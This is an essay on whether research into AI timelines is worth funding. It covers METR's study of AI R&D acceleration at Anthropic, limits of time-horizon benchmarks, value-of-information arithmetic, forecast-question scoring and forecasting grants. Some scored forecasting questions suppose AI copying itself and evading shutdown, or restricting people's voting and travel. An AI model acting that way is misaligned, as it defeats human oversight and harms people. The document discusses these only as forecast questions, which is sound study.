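But Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, in the system card, or safety document, it published with Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi made only minor revisions after METR's report and thought many others were correcting a mistake they should have noticed months before. METR's own team, however, had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. For people who distrusted Anthropic's figures, the study's main contribution was that outsiders confirmed them.

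Even that confirmation was partial. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other forecasters therefore have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

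### Have the forecasts become narrower?

Forecasts have moved earlier more clearly than they have narrowed. In August, the three authors at AI Futures Project reacted differently to the same new evidence. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his first forecast with the group, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

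Within three months, METR's finding had landed in the far tail of Kokotajlo's model. The three methods agreed in part because they shared a model of AI progress and the same people chose the inputs. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them. Agreement between such methods is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that start from different data. One surprise at the 4% level doesn't prove that the model was badly calibrated, and no total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times would have surprised METR. If the total were 1.3 times, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.24 times, which is much less surprising.

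In November all the authors put more than half of their probability for a Superhuman AI Researcher on a single year, a narrower forecast than Kokotajlo's in August. But the group's calculations still give different dates. The model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November have a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date, because it implies slower growth. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi (2026) put the chance of such an AI in 2027 slightly below 50% and warned against treating 2027 as the baseline.

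For forecasters in general, the record isn't good enough to show whether 80% intervals have shrunk. Many of the intervals in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* are guesses or extrapolations, because forecasters report their uncertainty in different ways. The paper also rounds forecast dates to four points between 2023 and April 2026. Forecasters who want others to check their calibration would have to publish comparable intervals each time they revise their forecasts.

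*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. This is an average over all the panel's questions, not only those about dates. If the split is similar for questions about dates, research that ended disagreement between experts would still leave about half the variation.

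### Measuring models that outgrow the tests

Better measurement narrows the uncertainty about how capable AI is now. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that these changes significantly tightened METR's estimates for recent models.

The gain did not last, because the models kept improving. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A test can measure a model's level precisely only if the model fails a reasonable number of the hardest tasks, and METR had too few tasks that hard. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also lists several recent models that METR hasn't measured.

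The estimates below the limit are rough too. METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and more for models near the top of the range. The note's author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. When a model solves nearly every task, the result also depends more on how analysts fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

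An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

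Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who fits one line to both ranges is wrongly assuming that these gains were equally hard.

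The choice of tasks matters even more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with results that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected a factor of 4. He thought the horizon was two or three times shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies. If all these ratios held for one model, a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks would mean 200 hours on the easily checked tasks, 3 to 5 hours on company work and 6 to 15 minutes on computer use. A forecast based on any one of these horizons can be years off, even if that horizon is accurate.

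METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. On one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like this can't be checked automatically, so someone has to judge each answer, which makes such tests slow to run.

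Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters should stop relying on tests and use records of real work. He found that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. His data and METR's study of Anthropic concern different companies and measure different things, so both could be right. But they push a forecast in opposite directions, and more data of either kind could leave a careful forecaster about as uncertain as before. Naam mostly left out Anthropic because it hasn't released comparable data.

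### What a forecaster can expect before the research begins

Nobody can sensibly expect research to make their timeline shorter. If a forecaster who gives early AI a 30% chance were sure that next year's evidence would raise it to 40%, they should say 40% now. The possible upward and downward changes, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* applies this rule. Its author had a sense of how other forecasters would soon revise their timelines, and took that as a reason to revise at once.

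Four years of mostly earlier dates are weaker evidence than they seem that forecasters broke this rule, though thezvi's complaint about late revisions is essentially that they did. The forecasters saw the same few models, so they made one error together rather than many separate ones. Someone who correctly gave fast progress a 20% chance would also move their dates earlier for years if progress turned out to be fast. In 2025, some of the same people moved their dates later.

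Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned a related idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. For a forecast *p* of a yes-or-no event, they measure movement as the sum of squared changes in *p* over time, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

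The foundation in the two-plan example starts with a forecast of 30%, where its uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it uses the study that is right 80% of the time, an "early" finding raises the forecast 33 points to 63%, and a "late" finding lowers it 20 points to 10%.

- Expected movement is 0.38 × 0.33² + 0.62 × 0.20², or about 0.067.
- Expected uncertainty after the study is 0.38 × 0.233 + 0.62 × 0.087, or about 0.143, which is 0.067 less than 0.21.

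Although the foundation's uncertainty falls on average, it rises from 0.21 to 0.233 after an "early" finding, because the new probability of 63% is nearer to even odds than the original 30%. A good study can leave a forecaster less sure than before, so a wider interval after a surprise doesn't show that the research failed. But forecasters who keep making large revisions without becoming more certain are probably overreacting to noise. Two or three years of revisions by a handful of people are too few to tell whether this has happened with AI timelines.

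The same rule holds for a forecast of a date, with variance as the measure of uncertainty. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, a 33-fold range, with a median of about 12 years. If this is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a research programme is expected to halve the variance, the interval would still cover a 12-fold range. With the median still at 12 years, it would run from about 3.5 to 41 years. But the median would probably move, since a typical revision would multiply or divide it by about 2.6, taking it to 32 years or to under 5. Halving the variance would be a remarkable success, but the planner would still have to prepare for a very wide range of dates, and would benefit more from the move in the median than from the narrower interval.

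### How predictable is the arrival of AI?

Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander asks how close forecasters already are to the limit of what can be predicted. He was replying to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets on sports results and box office takings beat simple statistical models by only 3–6%. Reeves suspects that little is left to gain.

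Alexander thinks sport is a poor guide because leagues work to keep contests even. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, have beaten a guess of 50% by about three times as much as markets did in sport. He gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will eventually surpass the best human forecasters by a wide margin. To estimate how far they might get, he compares the possible gain with earlier ones, such as the lead computers have built over human chess champions since 1997. He estimates that when a market gives 50% to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would give it 54–62% on average.

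In the two-plan example, that range corresponds to a study that raises the average probability someone assigns to the truth from 50% to 54–62%. Such a study is right about 64–75% of the time. It would be worth 0.28–0.90 points to the foundation, compared with 2.4 for certainty. If the foundation also had the robust plan, a study that is right less than 72% of the time would be worthless, and one at the top of the range would be worth only 0.06 points.

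Alexander's figures rest on rough conversions between scoring scales, and he doesn't claim otherwise. AI forecasters may also be further from the best human forecasters than he thinks. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professionals beat the bots in each of four quarterly Metaculus contests up to mid-2025, by 9 to 20 points. The gap was largest in the last contest, though the smallest gap could have been due to chance. The paper also cautions against trusting papers that claim parity, because many test the models on questions that have already resolved, so the models may already know the answers.

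Timelines may be more predictable than wars or elections. Alexander says, for example, that someone who fully understood AI and economics could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If so, most of the uncertainty about AI comes from missing knowledge, which research can in principle supply. But companies redact some of this knowledge, and some will exist only once they have trained larger models. Timelines also depend on decisions nobody has made yet, such as whether governments will slow development. AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out such slowdowns, which makes the forecasts easier to narrow.

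Forecasters also get little practice with distant dates. Someone who forecasts next month's events learns from hundreds of results. No AGI forecast made in 2026 has yet come true or failed, so researchers have no quick way to find out which methods work for dates decades away.

### Why the first studies can be worth nothing

Brundage assumed that the gains from timelines research had started high and were falling. Gains from research usually fall this way because people pick the easiest questions first, but the value of information doesn't have to follow that pattern. In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed that under certain conditions the first small amount of information adds almost no value, because a slightly better forecast leads to almost the same choice.

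The two-plan example has this property in an extreme form. A study that is right with probability *a* is worth 5.9*a* − 3.5 points to the foundation, or zero if that is negative. The value stays at zero until the study is right about 59% of the time and then rises in a straight line.

The next table adds the funder from earlier that splits its money between work for early AI and work for late AI, also starting at 30%. The last column shows the budget increase that would help this funder as much as the study would.

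| How often the study is right | Value to the foundation with two plans | Equivalent budget increase for the funder that divides its money |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 2% |
| 70% | 0.63 | 7% |
| 80% | 1.22 | 18% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 37% |
| 100% | 2.4 | 84% |

The second funder can adjust its spending slightly after any finding, without waiting for the evidence to cross a threshold. It still gains very little from a weak study, and each additional ten points of accuracy are worth more than the last. Cook's spending model shows the same pattern, with small changes in credence producing almost no gain.

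The value of a study depends on the probability a foundation starts with. A foundation that starts at the threshold of 38.5% has no preference between its two plans, so any evidence can give it a reason to choose one. A study that is right 60% of the time would be worth 0.62 points to that foundation, but only 0.04 to one that starts at 30%.

Each further gain in a study's accuracy usually takes more effort. Suppose researchers can only produce studies that are right 60% of the time, but can run several with unrelated errors. To the foundation at 30%, one such study is worth 0.04 points. Two are worth 0.30, because the foundation would act now if both found "early". Five are worth 0.53, ten 0.94 and twenty 1.37. The second study adds over six times as much as the first, and the eleventh to twentieth add an average of about 0.04 each.

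So a research programme can look worthless after its first result but still be well worth continuing, with diminishing returns setting in much later. A funder should compare the value of the whole programme with its cost, because asking only whether one more paper would change a decision would lead them to stop too early. But this pattern depends on studies having unrelated errors, since further studies that repeat the same mistake add no value. Timelines studies tend to share errors because many of them use METR's tasks, the same few companies' models and the judgments of the same small group of forecasters.

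This weakens Brundage's argument but doesn't refute it. He may be right that the work of persuading people was nearly complete by 2022. But for someone choosing between plans, small early returns don't show that later returns will be even smaller.

### Lead time

Even a perfectly accurate study has no value if decision-makers could learn the same answer just as soon by waiting. If Ord is right that the uncertainty will last until powerful AI arrives, they will learn little by waiting before then, but research also has little chance of settling the question.

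Lead time matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose the foundation spreads its spending evenly over five years and can switch plans at any time. The 80% study is worth 1.22 points if it guides all five years of spending. If events would reveal the same thing one year later, the study improves only one year's spending, and its value drops to about 0.24. With a lead of three months, it is worth about 0.06.

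If the foundation must choose by a certain day, however, research is worth its full value when it gives the answer before that day and events would have given it afterwards. If events would settle the matter before the deadline, the foundation can wait. If the study finishes after the deadline, it is useless for that choice. A study could therefore be worth nothing even if it gives the answer five years before events do, and a lead of one month could be enough for its full value.

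On their own, METR's time horizon measurements give almost no advance notice of what AI models can do. Testing a model takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes a result only after the company has released the model. Anyone who has used the model for a month may already have a fair idea of how good it is. The advance notice comes from extending the trend, so the finding that the doubling time is stable to within 10% is more useful to a forecaster than a precise horizon for any one model.

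METR's study of Anthropic had a longer lead over public releases because it covered models that had finished training between July and October and that nobody outside the company could use. But people who already believed the company's system cards could have learned the same thing from them several weeks before the study. The acceleration had begun about a year before METR described it.

What people can do with the lead time matters as much as its length. If the November forecasts are right, fully automated AI research is between a few months and a little over a year away. The student considering a two-year degree from January 2027 can still change plans. A government that needs two years to pass a law cannot finish in time, but it can start on emergency measures sooner. Brundage's team at OpenAI had enough warning of better language and image models but could do little with it until the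 models existed.

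## Which questions about timing are most worth researching?

Researchers could estimate the median date of powerful AI, the chance that AI fully automates AI research within the next two or three years, or how fast AI would improve after that automation. They could also measure what today's models can do. Progress on one question helps with the others, because forecasters base their dates partly on measurements of current models. But the answers affect different choices, and some take much longer to get.

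The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to rank questions by asking people how much each answer would change their forecast of something they care about. The scores are a good starting point, but they measure changes in belief, and a funder needs to know how much each answer would change decisions.

### How to score a question

The method starts from an "ultimate question" that nobody can settle for decades, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters then consider questions that will be answered sooner. For each one, they estimate the probability that the answer will be yes and, if so, the probability that the answer to the ultimate question will also be yes.

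Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues illustrate this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She gives a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. She also gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her probability of catastrophe rises to 28%. If it doesn't, her probability falls to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%, because her two possible revised forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must average out to her present one.

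The score is the share of her uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit for a forecast of 50% and 0 for a forecast of 0% or 100%.

| | Probability of catastrophe | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.722 |
| If the answer is yes (35% chance) | 28% | 0.855 |
| If the answer is no (65% chance) | 15.7% | 0.627 |
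| Average after the answer | 20% | 0.707 |

Alice expects the answer to remove 0.015 of her 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so the question scores 2.08%. A question whose answer would make her certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%.

A score of 2% is close to the best group score that people worried about AI gave to any real question that resolves by 2030. In the two-plan example, the study that is right 80% of the time would score about 27% for the foundation. A question that scored 5–10% would be about as informative to that foundation as a study that is right 63–69% of the time.

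### Which questions scored best

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for high-scoring questions by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks for about an hour each. Each person named events at successive dates that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into yes and no, with a revised probability on each branch.

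The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and the researchers used these ratings, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts rated a few questions each. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

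For the superforecasters, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The most informative question for them, at 6.3%, was whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without the world responding effectively. The most informative one for 2030, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems will be stopping large numbers of people from doing things like voting, travelling or using their money.

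These averages come from very few people. One superforecaster gave the 2030 event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This gives that forecaster a score of 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions on their list.

Rosenberg and colleagues worked with 22 people for eight weeks in spring 2023. Half were "concerned" participants, whose median probability of an existential catastrophe began at 25%, and half were "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, whose median began at 0.1%. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions, and the participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the best one for the concerned group scored 2.4% and the best one for the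 skeptics scored 1.2%. Each person's own best question scored higher, with a median of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

Neither study used the arrival date of powerful AI as its ultimate question, but several of the questions were about timing or capabilities. The table reports medians for the first four questions and means for the last two, so scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

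| Question | Study | Concerned participants | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will testers find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | Rosenberg and colleagues | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will economic growth exceed 15% in any year before 2070? | Rosenberg and colleagues | 8.93% | 0.02% |
| "AI writes AI" by 2030 | Rosenberg and colleagues | 0.40% | 0.03% |
| Will US growth average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030? | Rosenberg and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
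| Will machines match human intelligence before 2040? | McCaslin and colleagues | 4.19% | 0.14% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | McCaslin and colleagues | 0.64% | 1.68% |

The concerned experts would learn a lot from finding out whether AI will match people by 2040, and the skeptics almost nothing, though only four experts answered that question. The question about dangerous abilities was fairly informative for both groups. A yes would raise the median skeptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A no would reassure concerned participants, since AI would have progressed for years without developing those abilities. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from the two groups.

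Questions with high scores can also take a long time to resolve. The experts in *Conditional Trees* gave questions for 2050 and 2070 an average score of 5.9%, compared with 0.6% for questions that resolve by 2030. Their highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether the world in 2070 will still lack an AGI reliably aligned with human aims. The answer will come too late to help with any of the choices this literature discusses.

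Nobody yet knows whether forecasters will change their minds as much as they predicted, because the earliest questions in the study's main ratings resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten questions from the project to the public, so there will be more forecasts to check by then.

### When a change of belief changes no decision

A high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is useful. Suppose the foundation that gives early AI a 30% chance and switches plans at 38.5% is considering two questions. The first is whether models will improve faster this year than their recent trend. The second is whether a leading company will report that AI now runs its research without human help. The probabilities are invented.

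| | Faster than trend? | Research without human help? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of early AI after a yes | 38% | 60% |
| Chance of early AI after a no | 22% | 28.4% |
| Score | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Value to the foundation | 0 points | 0.14 points |

The question about the trend has the higher score, so a funder that ranked the questions by score alone would choose it. But answering it is worthless, because the foundation would build first whatever the answer. The answer to the question about unaided research is probably no, which would change very little. But there is a 5% chance that the answer is yes, in which case the foundation would switch to acting now and gain 2.8 points.

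One skeptic in the 2023 project thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Evidence that moved this person from 1% to 25% would score very well but wouldn't change the policy they support.

The conditional forecasts can also mislead someone deciding what to do. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster might raise their estimate of the risk after learning that the United States had regulated AI, because governments would be more likely to act if AI had become alarming. That update is sensible, but a campaigner deciding whether to support the law needs to know how the law itself would change the risk.

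Some high-scoring questions aren't research topics. Each group's best question for 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. The answer would be informative because those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but a funder can't commission a study of evidence that nobody has identified yet.

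A funder could fix much of this by also asking forecasters, for each question, what they would do if the answer were yes, what they would do if it were no, and how much worse off they would be if they chose wrongly. It should leave out any question that won't be answered before they have to choose.

### Four research targets compared

| Target | Choices it affects | When an answer can come |
|---|---|---|
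| Median date | How fast to give money away; projects that take decades | Not for years, though each new model gives some evidence |
| Chance of full automation of AI research in two or three years | Starting a long degree; large purchases; deploying today's best safety methods | Partial evidence within months |
| Speed of progress after automation | Whether safety work and new laws can wait until then | Partial evidence now; a full answer only once it is happening |
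| Present capabilities | When to apply protections that a company has promised | Weeks, if good tests exist |

Greenblatt thinks moderate differences in the median date for AGI matter little. One person who replied to him agreed up to a point but said the difference between a 10-year and a 100-year median "does matter a bunch". Another, who thought forecasters should take late arrival more seriously, gave a 15% chance that there will be no AGI by 2055, with 10 points of that mostly for technical reasons and 5 mostly for a lasting pause or a disaster. On the technical side, computing power might stop getting cheaper, or it might take decades to build AI that keeps learning after its training. The commenter expects models of these obstacles to affect the median more as the years pass without AGI.

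This research would be useful to a funder with 30-year projects, but not to one deciding what to do before 2029.

Findings about the next two or three years are the most likely to change decisions soon. In June, Greenblatt forecast a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by September 2028. That is just short of his own threshold for arguing hard about dates, which is more than 25% within two years. AI Futures Project's November forecast for a similar milestone is well past that threshold. People who believe the June forecast should probably make different choices about a two-year degree from people who believe the November one, so evidence that helps them decide between the two is valuable.

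Researchers can also get such evidence quickly, as METR showed with its 11-week study at Anthropic. Forecasts for the next two years can be scored soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. But the answers go out of date. If a study of the next 24 months takes six months, readers have only 18 months left to use it, and then researchers have to repeat the work for a new period.

Greenblatt thinks the speed of progress after automation matters much more than dates when making the case for AI risk. The 2023 project gives his view some support. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. More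 evidence that powerful AI will come this century wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, because both groups already expected it.

Differing views on the speed of AI progress only partly explain the four-century gap. Some skeptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that some tasks would need people for a long time. They also expected society to respond better to the dangers.

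A simple model shows why researchers might want to study speed before automation happens. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, and software that is twice as efficient does the work of twice as many researchers. Suppose also that each doubling of total research to date doubles software efficiency *r* times. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

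| Value of *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 18 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | About 1 year 5 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A government that needs two years to pass a law could wait for automation before starting if *r* is 1, but not if it is 1.5. The best choice changes at an *r* of about 1.2. Researchers can estimate *r* now by comparing past gains in efficiency with the research that went into them, though AI companies hold much of the data. The model leaves out the possibility that experiments will need more computing power than the company has, which would slow progress.

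An estimate of *r* would stay useful whether automation comes in 2027 or 2040, so research on speed keeps its value longer than research on the next two years. That makes it the better target for a funder with no large choices to make soon. But if the November forecasts are right, a study has to finish within months to help governments prepare.

**Present capabilities.** Measuring what models can do now matters most directly to companies that have promised protections once a model reaches a stated level of ability. A company that underestimates its model will apply the protections too late. Good measurements also improve forecasts of the next two years, so they can be worth funding even if the funder has no direct use for them. In 2023, the question about testers finding dangerous abilities was one of the few near-term questions that scored well with both groups, which suggests that such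 tests can also persuade people who distrust theoretical arguments.

The main obstacle is that models become too capable for existing tests to measure reliably, as METR found when time horizons reached 16 hours. A funder with decisions to make before 2029 would probably do best to pay for harder tests and for outside researchers to work inside AI companies, because both would also improve estimates of the next two years.

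### Models that forecasters can update quickly

A commenter replying to Greenblatt thought most of the value of timelines research comes from building models that forecasters can update quickly as new facts appear. Without a model, forecasters would have to work out what a fact means after learning it, and they might not know which facts to look for. The commenter added that people who disagree about a model's inputs can still use the same model, which makes it easier for them to coordinate.

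For its November update, for example, the AI Futures Project already had a model that linked the speed-up from AI to the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher, so it could use METR's findings to calculate new dates. The model had given such a speed-up only a small chance, which was also a reason to doubt its inputs.

The time a ready-made model saves on any single finding is worth only a little. In the example with five years of steady spending, getting the 80% study's answer three months earlier was worth 0.06 points. The gain is larger if the model speeds up the response to every new finding.

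A model that gives quick answers can still be wrong, so forecasters can check it by running it on the past. Another person in the same discussion criticised a model of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. They said that even with the most optimistic inputs, the model never wrongly showed an explosion in the past, which they thought was a bad sign. If no plausible inputs could have produced a false alarm, the lack of one is no evidence that the model is right about the future.

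## Is timelines research worth what it costs?

Funders don't publish a total for their spending on AI timelines research. The organisations that do most of it also collect other data on AI, forecast other events and run public websites, so their grants give only a rough idea of the cost.

### What the grants pay for

The largest recent grant went to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that gathers data on AI models, computing power and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for October 2026. This is nearly half of the $47.8 million Coefficient Giving has given Epoch since June 2022.

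Forecasters use Epoch's data, but much of its work has little to do with AI timelines. In March 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. Epoch also built FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and worked with the Electric Power Research Institute on how much energy AI training uses.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel on AI, received two grants in February 2025 totalling $10.08 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. The grants fund research on how to forecast threats to human survival, how large those threats are and which early warning signs to watch for. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* reproduces an earlier notice of $6.3 million over three years to build a forecasting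 platform and test methods. The institute also received $150,000 for a project that brought together forecasters who disagree about AI, probably the one that Rosenberg and colleagues ran in 2023.

Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus totaling $11.9 million, most of which went into developing the website. When Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in May 2022, it expected the improvements to help people plan for extreme risks from AI and engineered pathogens, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*. Only two of the grants, making up about 5% of the total, were specifically about AI. One was a $100,000 contract on the future of machine learning, which Carl Shulman recommended. The other was $532,400 for tournaments that compare language models with human forecasters, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*.

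These three organisations have received about $76 million from one funder since 2022, apart from a few small early grants. Most of it probably paid for work other than timelines research. The sum also leaves out METR and AI Futures Project, whose work has moved forecasts most in the past year.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving used to have a separate fund for forecasting. Its *Request for Proposals* invited projects on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, with $8–10 million in planned awards. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund stopped operating on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

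It gave no reason in either announcement. The closure also affected some existing grantees. In April, Sempere (2026) disclosed in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that a grant related to his forecasting newsletter would not be renewed.

Seven months after closing the fund, Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch. The grant shows that the funder will still pay a lot for data on AI progress. But it is general support, and Epoch doesn't state how many years it covers, so it is weak evidence of how much the funder would pay for a better estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. The closure and the grant also don't establish that the funder now prefers measuring AI to collecting people's probabilities, because it can still fund forecasting without a dedicated fund. One person who welcomed the closure expected forecasting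 projects to become more useful because they would have to compete with other work on AI or biosecurity.

### The argument for stopping

Shortly after the closure, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that donors should stop funding forecasting altogether. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, so he would gain status if people valued forecasting more.

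He compares forecasting to blockchain because supporters of both go looking for problems their tool might solve. He estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and thinks the results should be visible by now. Donors to other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI laws that have passed or nearly passed. He knows of little evidence that a forecast has led to a demonstrably better decision about anything important. The early grants may have been reasonable as long shots, but he argues that funders who back long shots have to drop the ones that fail.

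He thinks forecasting is still funded because it has become part of the culture of effective altruism, as an enjoyable game that lets people feel they are improving the world when they move a market from 57% to 53%. He also argues that if forecasts were valuable, donors would mostly pay forecasting teams or subsidise markets on important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and tools.

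His $100 million total is uncertain. He took his figures from the funder's spreadsheets, but a member of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had not received the "millions" he claimed and that it earned most of its money from clients. He accepted the correction. He also wrote that Sage, which makes forecasting software, had received millions, but the grants listed alongside Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research* total $550,000 for Sage and $200,000 for the Swift Centre. Those lists may be incomplete. The grants to the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus described above come to about $28 million, so most of his total must come from other grants. According to one commenter, the Forecasting Fund gave away $15.9 million in 2025.

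Another commenter estimated that donors interested in AI and the long-term future spend perhaps $10 million a year on forecasting, and thought that was reasonable. That figure includes work such as *AI 2027* and METR's, and Abramovitch's criticisms of platforms and games don't really apply to that work.

Some of his critics agreed with much of what he said. A superforecaster who works at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, thought effective altruists held forecasting in higher regard than the evidence justified. The superforecaster doubted that funders should pay for more precise probabilities, because no important institution would act differently on 63% than on 65%. But they thought it was too early to judge the whole field, and that forecasting could help institutions reason better. When they investigated a grant to start a forecasting team at a security think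 tank, nearly everyone they interviewed saw accurate forecasts as a by-product and cared more about having to write clear questions and bring disagreements into the open. A value-of-information calculation leaves out these benefits because it includes only how the answer improves the decision.

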